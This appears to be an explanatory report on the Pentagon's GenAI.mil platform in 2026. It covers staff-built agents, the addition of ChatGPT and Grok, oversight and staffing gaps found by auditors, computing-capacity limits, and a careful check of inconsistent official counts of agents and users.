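A new version of Gemini can also change how an agent behaves. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their release, so agents that staff had tested on one model could soon be running on another. The department would get better models sooner, but someone should rerun the tests each time the model changes.

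The Pentagon learned in early 2026 that it could suddenly lose a supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defense leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they risked losing access to it. The department then cut ties with the company. This did not disrupt GenAI.mil's agents, which ran on Google's models, but a similar dispute with Google would affect all of them.

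The department has responded by offering several companies' products. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, which it added later, also has IL5 accreditation for CUI and lets users make custom GPTs. Staff could switch to it if they lost Gemini, but the department did not mention any way to transfer their existing agents.

### The argument from speed

Officials also responded to concerns about these risks by arguing that delay is dangerous too. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told the symposium at which Malpass spoke that the department was in a race. He said technology was changing faster and the military could not take five to ten years to adopt something new. Malpass said he also favored going fast.

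This argument is strongest for AI that affects combat. An enemy gains little if an American battalion takes an extra day to write its after-action reports. But delay also causes problems in office work. If the department had insisted on approving each agent, some people would probably have gone back to public chatbots, and those who followed the rules would have spent hours on work that a simple agent could do.

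However, the arguments for speed are mostly objections to slow checks on everything. Testing the most popular agents, requiring approval before an agent sends a message, and recording who owns each agent would delay very few people, and none of these steps takes five to ten years.

### Rules and audits

Hegseth's January strategy had called for a playbook on building and deploying agents securely. The CDAO is responsible for more general AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two efforts to update that policy. CDAO officials told GAO that the Policy Branch planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy, and groups from several agencies were comparing uses of AI with current rules to find gaps. A Senate committee had requested the review in its report on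 the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill, well before GenAI.mil opened.

GAO examined "Responsible AI", the department's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO provides the guidance, and the services and defense agencies carry it out. By February 2026, a month before staff got Agent Designer, the CDAO division in charge of the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the program's 64 lines of work were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

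The council through which the services coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four organizations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other organizations' practices while it was setting up its own oversight. The council has met since, but it has no charter and "is at risk of lapsing again", according to GAO as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

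GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after it went into service, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. The answers date from the summer of 2025, and ten cases cannot represent the whole department, but they are relevant to GenAI.mil. These projects were important enough for a service or agency to choose as its example, and an agent that one employee builds quickly is unlikely to get closer attention.

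In February, CDAO officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and thought the true number was probably higher. Two months later, staff had built more than 100,000 agents. The two figures count different things. Because all of GenAI.mil could be counted as one use, even a complete inventory of AI uses might not mention any staff-built agents.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO still listed them as open in late October. In a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GAO recommended that the department systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and the department agreed.

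On 29 June, the department's inspector general opened a follow-up on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The most relevant is the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) governance of AI, which came out more than a year before GenAI.mil. Two of the others are about quantum technology, and the other two are classified. The memo opening the follow-up does not mention GenAI.mil, but the evaluators will work in Michael's office, which owns the platform, and they can change their objective during the evaluation.

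## ChatGPT, Grok and the shortage of computing capacity, August to September 2026

On 31 August 2026 the Defense Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT came with custom GPTs, so staff could build assistants in a second company's tool. Three weeks later CDAO head Cameron Stanley warned that the department lacked the computing capacity to keep up with the spread of AI. Agents could make the shortage much worse, because one busy agent can process as much text as thousands of chat questions.

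### What the two new products offer

Both products were slow to arrive. The department had signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025, which it announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and in June one of its officials still expected to launch in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defense official who had worked on testing models told Nextgov that preparing one for the platform was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency finds the computers and builds the environment the model runs in. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

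ChatGPT Mil, the military's version of ChatGPT, offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, with more features to come, according to the Department of War. A project keeps the files and conversations for a long piece of work in one place. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) that the product also has an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations. The person said the product launched with GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's latest model. The department therefore started its ChatGPT users on an older model, although Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of release.

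Grok for Government comes from Starshield AI, part of Elon Musk's merged xAI and SpaceX. Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Expert modes and save reusable "playbooks" that capture "institutional knowledge", according to the Department of War. The department suggested using it for market research in contracting and for managing supply chains. Grok and ChatGPT both have the same IL5 accreditation as Gemini.

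The three products overlap a great deal. A defense official told Nextgov they liked Gemini for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's news service, suggests that users could get a second and third opinion. This could help in checking agents' work. For example, if the contracting brigade at Fort Hood moved its review agent to ChatGPT Mil, that agent would be somewhat less likely to miss the same problems as the agent that writes the work statements.

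Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power.

Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

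### Custom GPTs compared with Agent Designer agents

A custom GPT can do much the same job as a simple agent in Agent Designer. DefenseScoop's source said staff could use ChatGPT Mil to set up repeatable tasks such as filling out travel forms or responding to contracting opportunities. Someone might write instructions for a travel GPT, attach the travel rules, and share the GPT with an office. A colleague would then type in the dates and destination and get the text for each box on the form. The colleague would still have to enter that text in the travel system unless the GPT could access it.

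The main differences are in what an assistant can do without a person starting it, and in what it can read:

| Feature | Agent Designer, spring and summer 2026 | Custom GPTs in ChatGPT Mil, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions and files | Yes | Yes, as in ordinary custom GPTs |
| Sub-agents | Yes | Not announced |
| Scheduled runs | Yes | Not announced |
| Email and SharePoint | No, according to Schaeffer | Not announced |
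| The Pentagon's policy library | Gemini first, though custom agents may not have it | Later, if at all |

The last row matters most for people who answer questions about regulations. The CDAO moved the GAMECHANGER policy library to GenAI.mil in the summer and, according to the Department of War, said it would connect the documents to the platform's AI products "starting with Gemini Enterprise". Until the other products have the library, Gemini is probably the best place to build an assistant for uniform rules. The choice of tool hardly matters for a job that needs only a template and a page of instructions, such as the sergeant's after-action reports.

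Grok's playbooks may be a third way to save instructions for reuse. The department has not explained what they contain or whether they can do anything by themselves.

### Moving agents and counting them

In its statement on Grok, the Department of War wrote that adding the product was "eliminating vendor lock". That is true for someone who uses chat to draft an email, since they can easily switch to another product. But the department has not announced a way to transfer agents, and an agent with a schedule and three sub-agents may have no equivalent in ChatGPT Mil.

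The agent counts from April, May and June cannot include custom GPTs, because ChatGPT Mil was not on the platform until 31 August. Officials have not said whether later totals include them. If they do, a clerk who copies an agent into ChatGPT Mil to compare the two versions would add two assistants to the total for one job. It is also unclear whether a playbook, a saved set of instructions in Grok, would count as an agent.

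### Plans for secret and top-secret networks

All three products on GenAI.mil handle unclassified information. In May the department made agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks at Impact Level 6 (information up to secret) and Impact Level 7 (highly restricted data). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the office wanted GenAI.mil itself to work at both levels. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Stanley was still "looking at" higher levels in the summer.

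James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said at the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September that the department would bring frontier models, the most advanced ones, to its secret and top-secret networks. It would also bring them to special access programs, which limit particularly sensitive information to people on an approved list. He gave no dates, according to Harper.

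These officials were talking about models and the platform, and access to a model does not necessarily include a tool for building agents. The clearest statement about agents is still from March, when Emil Michael told Bloomberg that they would reach classified and top-secret networks later and mentioned talks with Google about it. It is unclear whether he meant that staff would build their own agents there or get ready-made ones.

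The department would have good reason to hold back the building tool. If sharing an agent also shares its attached files, as in the commercial product, a user in a special access program could reveal secrets to someone who is not on the program's access list. The department would have to change how sharing works before giving staff the tool.

The department was also replacing Claude on these networks. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and military users were slow to give them up, according to Federal News Network. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

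Each new network also needs its own computers. Classified data has to stay on approved equipment, so the department cannot send classified requests to idle machines on the unclassified network.

### Stanley's warning

Stanley raised the problem of computing capacity at the same conference as Mazol. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said, according to Harper. He said the whole industry had the same problem. His concern was inference, the work a computer does each time a trained model answers a request. Training a model is expensive, but its developer does it once. Inference costs money for every request, so the total grows with use.

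He gave no figures, so we can't easily tell how close GenAI.mil was to its limits. The Army had already run into limits on another platform, AskSage. In May its chief information officer offered unlimited tokens, the units in which suppliers measure use. By mid-June the Army had used up its supply and brought back limits, according to an email to researchers at its Combat Capabilities Development Command, which Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* quotes from *Wired*. The email did not promise more tokens after 1 October. Hale (2026) wrote in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that troops had used up their allowances faster than expected.

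The Army used up the token allowance it had paid for, while Stanley was worried about a shortage of machines. An organization with enough money can solve the Army's problem by buying more tokens, but only if someone has the computers to process them. Still, the Army's experience shows how quickly people use AI when they don't have to pay for it. Suhy (2026), the technology chief of Greystones Group, argued in *Washington Technology* that the Pentagon should decide how to allocate tokens before it buys them.

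### Why agents use more computing than chat

An agent can use a lot of computing capacity because it may call the model several times for one task, read long documents on each call, and run again on a schedule even when no one needs the result.

Suppose a maintenance office wants to check a short public safety notice against its own 90-page manual. The figures below are invented, with these assumptions:

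- The manual is 60,000 tokens long, or about 45,000 words.
- The request, including the notice, is 500 tokens, and so is each answer.
- A main agent calls the model twice, once to divide the work and once to combine the results. Each of its three sub-agents calls the model once.
- The model reads the whole manual on every call.

| What the office runs | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A chat question about the notice, without the manual | 1 | 1,000 |
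| A single agent with the manual attached | 1 | 61,000 |
| A main agent and three sub-agents | 5 | 305,000 |
| The same group, every working day for four weeks | 100 | 6,100,000 |

The scheduled group uses as many tokens in a month as 6,100 chat questions. Michael's figure of 65 million prompts in five months averages 13 million a month across the platform. If every prompt were a chat question of 1,000 tokens, about 2,100 of these scheduled groups would use as many tokens as all the prompts combined. Those 2,100 groups would equal 2% of the number of agents that staff had built by April.

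The difference in actual computing would be smaller, because a model needs less computation to read a token than to write one, and suppliers can store the processed form of a document so that the model does not have to reprocess it on each call. Attaching the manual to an ordinary chat would also use about as much computing as the single agent in the second row. Most of the agents on GenAI.mil probably use much less. The sergeant's agent has a short template and half a page of instructions, and an agent that nobody opens uses no inference at all. A few thousand heavily used agents could therefore take up more capacity than several hundred thousand idle ones, and the Pentagon's agent counts do not distinguish between them.

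### Smaller models and better-planned agents

Stanley proposed reducing the cost of inference by making sure models are "fit for purpose", with the right size and scope for each job. A smaller model does fewer calculations for each token. It can often sort messages or fill in a form as well as a large one, but it is more likely to fail at a long chain of reasoning.

In the maintenance office, the three sub-agents could run on a small model while the main agent stayed on a large one. If the small model needs a tenth of the computing per token, the group's five calls would use as much computing as 2.3 calls to the large model, a saving of 54%. The saving would disappear if the small model made so many mistakes that people had to rerun the task.

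Changing how the agent reads the manual would save more. If the software searched the manual and passed on only the relevant two pages or so, about 1,500 tokens, each call would take 2,500 tokens instead of 61,000. That would save 96% without changing models, but the agent would give worse answers whenever the search missed a relevant page, such as one containing a safety warning.

Agent makers have little reason to do any of this. They choose the model when they set up an agent, and a clerk who sees no bill will naturally pick the one that sounds best. Grok's Auto mode presumably makes the choice for the user. The department could do the same by starting every new agent on a small model and letting the maker switch if the answers are poor.

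Stanley also said the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and maps agentic workflows, according to Harper, who reported no further details. Mapping a workflow normally means writing down each step of a job and who does it before deciding what to automate. Some steps turn out not to need a language model. In the sergeant's report, for example, a spreadsheet could calculate more cheaply and reliably that firing began 85 minutes late. Mapping workflows first would be a change from the spring, when the department gave 3 million people a tool for building agents and encouraged them to try it. It could produce fewer agents that each do more, though an office that had to map its workflow first might never build a small agent that would have saved it an hour a week.

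By early December the department had not announced any limits on agents on GenAI.mil, or said how much computing they use or what the platform costs to run. The contracts of up to $200 million that it signed with each of its AI suppliers in 2025 give little indication of the running cost, because they set a maximum and cover other work too. More detail may be slow to appear. Since it was renamed in November, Stanley's office has removed basic information about its current priorities from its website, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several of the office's senior jobs were vacant.

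## The half-million figure of November 2026

The claim that Defense Department staff have deployed more than half a million custom agents comes from a Google-sponsored page published in early November 2026. Google sells the tool staff use to build the agents. Neither the Pentagon nor any independent news outlet appears to have published the same total since. The figure is still plausible, because staff could have reached it even while building agents slightly more slowly than they did in the spring.

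### A download page for defense leaders

The page is on Defense One, a military news site, and is sponsored by Google Public Sector, which sells to governments. It offers a guide for leaders who want to "safely scale agents". To download the guide, readers give their name, employer, phone number and rank or pay grade, and the publisher may share these details with sponsors. The page is meant to find customers, so Google has good reason to put a large number at the top.

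The half-million figure appears in a single sentence, which gives no source or date for the count. The file name of the page's preview image contains the digits 261102, so someone probably made the image on 2 November, and the count is likely to be at least that old. Google may well know the true number because the agents run on its software, or the Pentagon may have supplied the figure.

Earlier in the year, Google's sponsored articles had credited such figures to officials. The one AFCEA published in the summer attributed "hundreds of thousands of agents" to the Pentagon. Google Public Sector's *From backlogs to battle-ready* (2026), an August page about agents on GenAI.mil, took its user total from Pentagon officials and gave no agent total. Its four examples of agents came from a contractor, Accenture Federal Services, which had not built them on GenAI.mil.

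Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a second download page from November, gives GenAI.mil 1.7 million "daily users", although a Pentagon official had used that number for everyone who had ever tried the platform. The agent count may have changed meaning in the same way, which is a reason for caution. For example, the platform might record that someone created an agent, and a marketing writer might call that agent "deployed".

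A separate half-million figure refers to people. In September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the platform had "about half a million power users", meaning people who use generative AI almost every day, according to Harper. The two figures could be confused, but there is no sign that anyone at Google did so, and the page refers specifically to custom agents.

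### What officials said between May and September

The first official total above April's 103,000 came on 1 May, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Most of this announcement is about putting commercial AI on secret networks, but one paragraph praises GenAI.mil, whose users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months". The announcement is undated, so the date here comes from *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special operations association. The five months are counted from the platform's launch, although staff had had Agent Designer for only seven weeks.

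On 26 June the CDAO used almost the same sentence in its notice about the GAMECHANGER policy library. It changed five months to six and raised the number of users from 1.3 million to 1.6 million, but kept "hundreds of thousands" for the number of agents. That phrase covers anything from 200,000 to 900,000, so the CDAO could have reused it without counting the agents again.

Four days later, CDAO head Cameron Stanley told an Amazon conference that GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards. His own office had given a higher number. In May, he had similarly told Congress about 60,000 agents two weeks after the announcement of hundreds of thousands. He may again have been using old figures. "More than 100,000" is also literally true of 250,000, though an official proud of the tool would normally give the larger number.

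Harper's September article also gives the figure of 100,000 agents, but it attributes it to an official who spoke "earlier this year" and links to DefenseScoop's April report. So it does not show that the total was still 100,000 in September.

### The rate of growth

With Google's figure for the first week and the official count for mid-April, the growth looks like this:

- First week: 40,000 agents
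- Next four weeks: (103,000 − 40,000) ÷ 4 = about 16,000 a week
- Mid-April to 2 November: (500,000 − 103,000) ÷ 29 = about 14,000 a week

After an initial rush, staff built agents at a fairly steady pace. The total grew almost fivefold in the 29 weeks between April and November, but the pace did not increase. At the April rate, the total would have passed half a million a few weeks sooner.

Stanley's lower figure for March, which is probably closer to the truth, makes the later months look slower. If staff had built 20,000 agents by 18 March, they built about 21,500 a week from then until mid-April, and a third fewer per week after that.

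The November total is rough, but correcting it would still leave the later rate close to the spring rate. If "more than half a million" meant 600,000, the later rate would be about 17,000 a week. If Google's count was already a month old when the page went up, the rate would be about 16,000.

The seven-month average doesn't show whether the pace changed. Staff may have built few agents in the summer and many in the autumn, especially if the total includes custom GPTs, which they could make from 31 August. But Google probably left those out, because it has little reason to advertise assistants made with OpenAI's product.

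The number of users also grew, so the weekly number of new agents per user fell. In April, the platform had 1.3 million users, who were adding about 12 agents a week per thousand users. With 1.7 million users and 14,000 new agents a week, the rate is about eight.

The official statements are easier to judge beside the totals that steady growth from mid-April to November would have produced:

| Date | Published total | Total with steady growth | Source |
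|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Hundreds of thousands | 140,000 | War Department |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | 160,000 | Stanley |
| 26 June | Hundreds of thousands | 250,000 | CDAO |
| 30 June | More than 100,000 | 250,000 | Stanley, in Edwards |
| 23 September | 100,000, from April | 420,000 | Harper |
| 2 November | More than 500,000 | 500,000 | Defense One |

The third column assumes that Google's half-million figure is right, so it cannot confirm that figure. It does show that the May announcement fits badly with the other figures. For staff to have had even 200,000 agents by 1 May, they would have had to build 40,000 a week in the second half of April, as many as in Google's first week, and then slow to about 11,000 a week for the next six months.

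A burst like that is possible, but nobody mentioned one. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, was still citing 100,000 agents on 23 April, which would leave eight days to build another 100,000. More likely, whoever wrote the announcement described a figure slightly above 100,000 as "hundreds of thousands". The phrase could have become accurate by late June.

Stanley's two figures would also fit a count of only the agents that people had used. The increase from 60,000 in mid-May to 100,000 at the end of June is about 6,000 a week, and at that rate the total would have been around 200,000 in early November. The estimate is fragile because he gave both numbers as minimums and the first was probably out of date. Still, it shows that two honest counts of the same platform could differ widely depending on whether they include unused agents.

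### How many people use GenAI.mil

The user totals have a similar problem because news reports have often treated three different figures from officials as the same: the number of people who have ever used the platform, the number who use it every day, and the number who use any AI in the department.

The 1.5 million figure from June is the most confusing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 12 June that 1.5 million out of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop, so The Next Web reported 1.5 million daily users. But *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Michael had used the same number three weeks earlier for the department's whole AI user base, and it puts GenAI.mil itself at 1.3 million.

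If 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil every day, they would have been about 94% of the 1.6 million who had ever opened it, by the CDAO's June total. Hardly any software is used daily by so large a share of the people who have tried it, and some people had mistaken the pop-up that introduced GenAI.mil for a hack.

The number of prompts also rules out 1.5 million daily users. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in June that users had written more than 77 million prompts, according to AFCEA. The platform had been open for roughly 130 working days, so users wrote an average of about 600,000 prompts a day. That would take 600,000 people writing one prompt each, or 120,000 writing five. June may have been busier than average, but 1.5 million people writing one prompt a day would have produced all 77 million in ten weeks.

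Mazol's September figure of half a million daily users is much more believable, though it too can be right only if people were writing more prompts than in the first six months. He said they "seem to be" using generative AI nearly every day, which sounds like an estimate.

| Date in 2026 | People | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 1.5 million | AI users across the department | Michael, in Smith |
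| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Michael, in DefenseScoop |
| June | Over 1.3 million | Unique users of GenAI.mil | Hegseth, in AFCEA |
| 26 June | Over 1.6 million | People who have used GenAI.mil | CDAO |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who have used GenAI.mil | Mazol, in Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using generative AI almost daily | Mazol, in Harper |

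The total of 1.7 million users barely moved all summer. Kelley (2026) reported it on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The department gave the same figure when it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to Fortune (2026), and Mazol was still using it three weeks later. Perhaps nearly everyone with a desk job had tried the platform by July, but it is at least as likely that officials were repeating an old number.

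On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to a senior official. It cannot be a count of individuals if only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform by then. If Mazol's number dated from the summer, ChatGPT and Grok could have brought in several hundred thousand new people since. The weekly figure could also count someone who tried both Gemini and ChatGPT as two users. If it does count individuals, two-thirds of the department's 3 million people used GenAI.mil that week, and 1.7 million is too low a total to use for November.

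### Agents per user

Dividing 500,000 agents by 1.7 million users gives 0.29 agents per user, or one for every three or four users. With 2 million users, the ratio is one for every four. In April, it was one for every 13.

This doesn't mean that a quarter of the users have built an agent. The number of builders depends on how many agents each of them made:

| Agents per builder | Builders | Share of 1.7 million users |
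|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 29% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 3% |

The higher numbers of agents per builder are plausible. Someone whose first agent gives poor answers may start a new one instead of correcting it. A person who likes the tool will build an agent for every recurring task. Offices that copy each other's agents, as the contracting offices do, also increase the total. Many people must also use agents without having built one, since the most popular agents had thousands of users in April.

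The number of agents happens to be about the same as the number of Mazol's power users. Many people who use AI every day probably just type questions into the chat, so the match doesn't show that each power user has built an agent.

### Built, deployed and in use

The official who gave Breaking Defense the April count said "built", while the Defense Department's announcements and Google's November page use "deployed". In the commercial version of Agent Designer, clicking "Create" both saves an agent and puts it into service. If the platform counts those clicks, "built" and "deployed" refer to the same number, which includes agents that people made only to try the tool.

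Suppose the staff of one company start ten agents over the summer. They abandon three in the preview, save the other seven, and later delete two of those. In October they open only two of the remaining five. An official could truthfully report any of these totals:

| What the official counts | Agents |
|---|---|
| Started in Agent Designer | 10 |
| Saved at some point | 7 |
| Still on the platform | 5 |
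| Opened in October | 2 |

Google wrote that personnel "have deployed" the agents "since its initial rollout", which suggests a running total like the one in the second row. Such a total never falls, so it would still include the range sergeant's agent after she deleted it.

The last row would be the most useful one for the whole department, but nobody has published it. The latest figure for sessions is April's 180,000 a week. If that had not changed by November, at least 320,000 of the 500,000 agents would have gone unused in any given week, even if every session used a different agent. Staff would have needed to run about 870,000 sessions a week to match April's average use per agent. Use may well have grown that much, with more people on the platform and two more products, but there are no numbers to check this against.

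An agency's list of AI projects can differ greatly from a count of its agents. Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, said in Google Public Sector's August article that the agency had about 55 AI "business use cases" in production and another 200 waiting. If the agency's 25,000 people built agents at the same rate as the rest of the department, they would have made about 4,000. The agency presumably planned and approved each use case, while an agent can be one clerk's saved instructions.

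The Pentagon has also not published how many people have built an agent, how many agents have more than one user, or how many their owners have deleted. The Marine Corps's planned registry could provide some of these figures for that service. The Pentagon has not disclosed error rates or any internal assessment of GenAI.mil's output either, as The Next Web pointed out in June. The platform can probably count users and sessions automatically, but measuring errors requires someone to read the drafts.

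### What disappeared from the office's website

In November it also became harder to find out whom to ask about the agents. An earlier version of the CDAO's website named its chief of staff, the directors of its two large data and targeting programs, and separate deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise work and policy. GenAI.mil is an enterprise project, so questions about its agents would probably have gone to David Jin, the acting deputy for that area.

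After the office was renamed on 13 November, its staff cut the leadership page to Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, and removed details of the office's current priorities, according to Vincent. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the office's main software for command and targeting, or describe the office's other senior posts. They also did not explain how the office is currently organized.

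Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that removing information about leaders during a transition damages trust. He was talking mainly about Maven, where a mistake can do much more harm than a bad after-action report. Some of the gaps may be temporary, since an office with vacant posts has fewer names to list.

The website changes do not explain why Google's total is unconfirmed, because the page with the half-million figure went up before them. Officials had also never relied on the leadership page to publish agent counts. They gave the counts in speeches, press releases, testimony and answers to reporters, and they could still confirm or correct the half-million figure that way.
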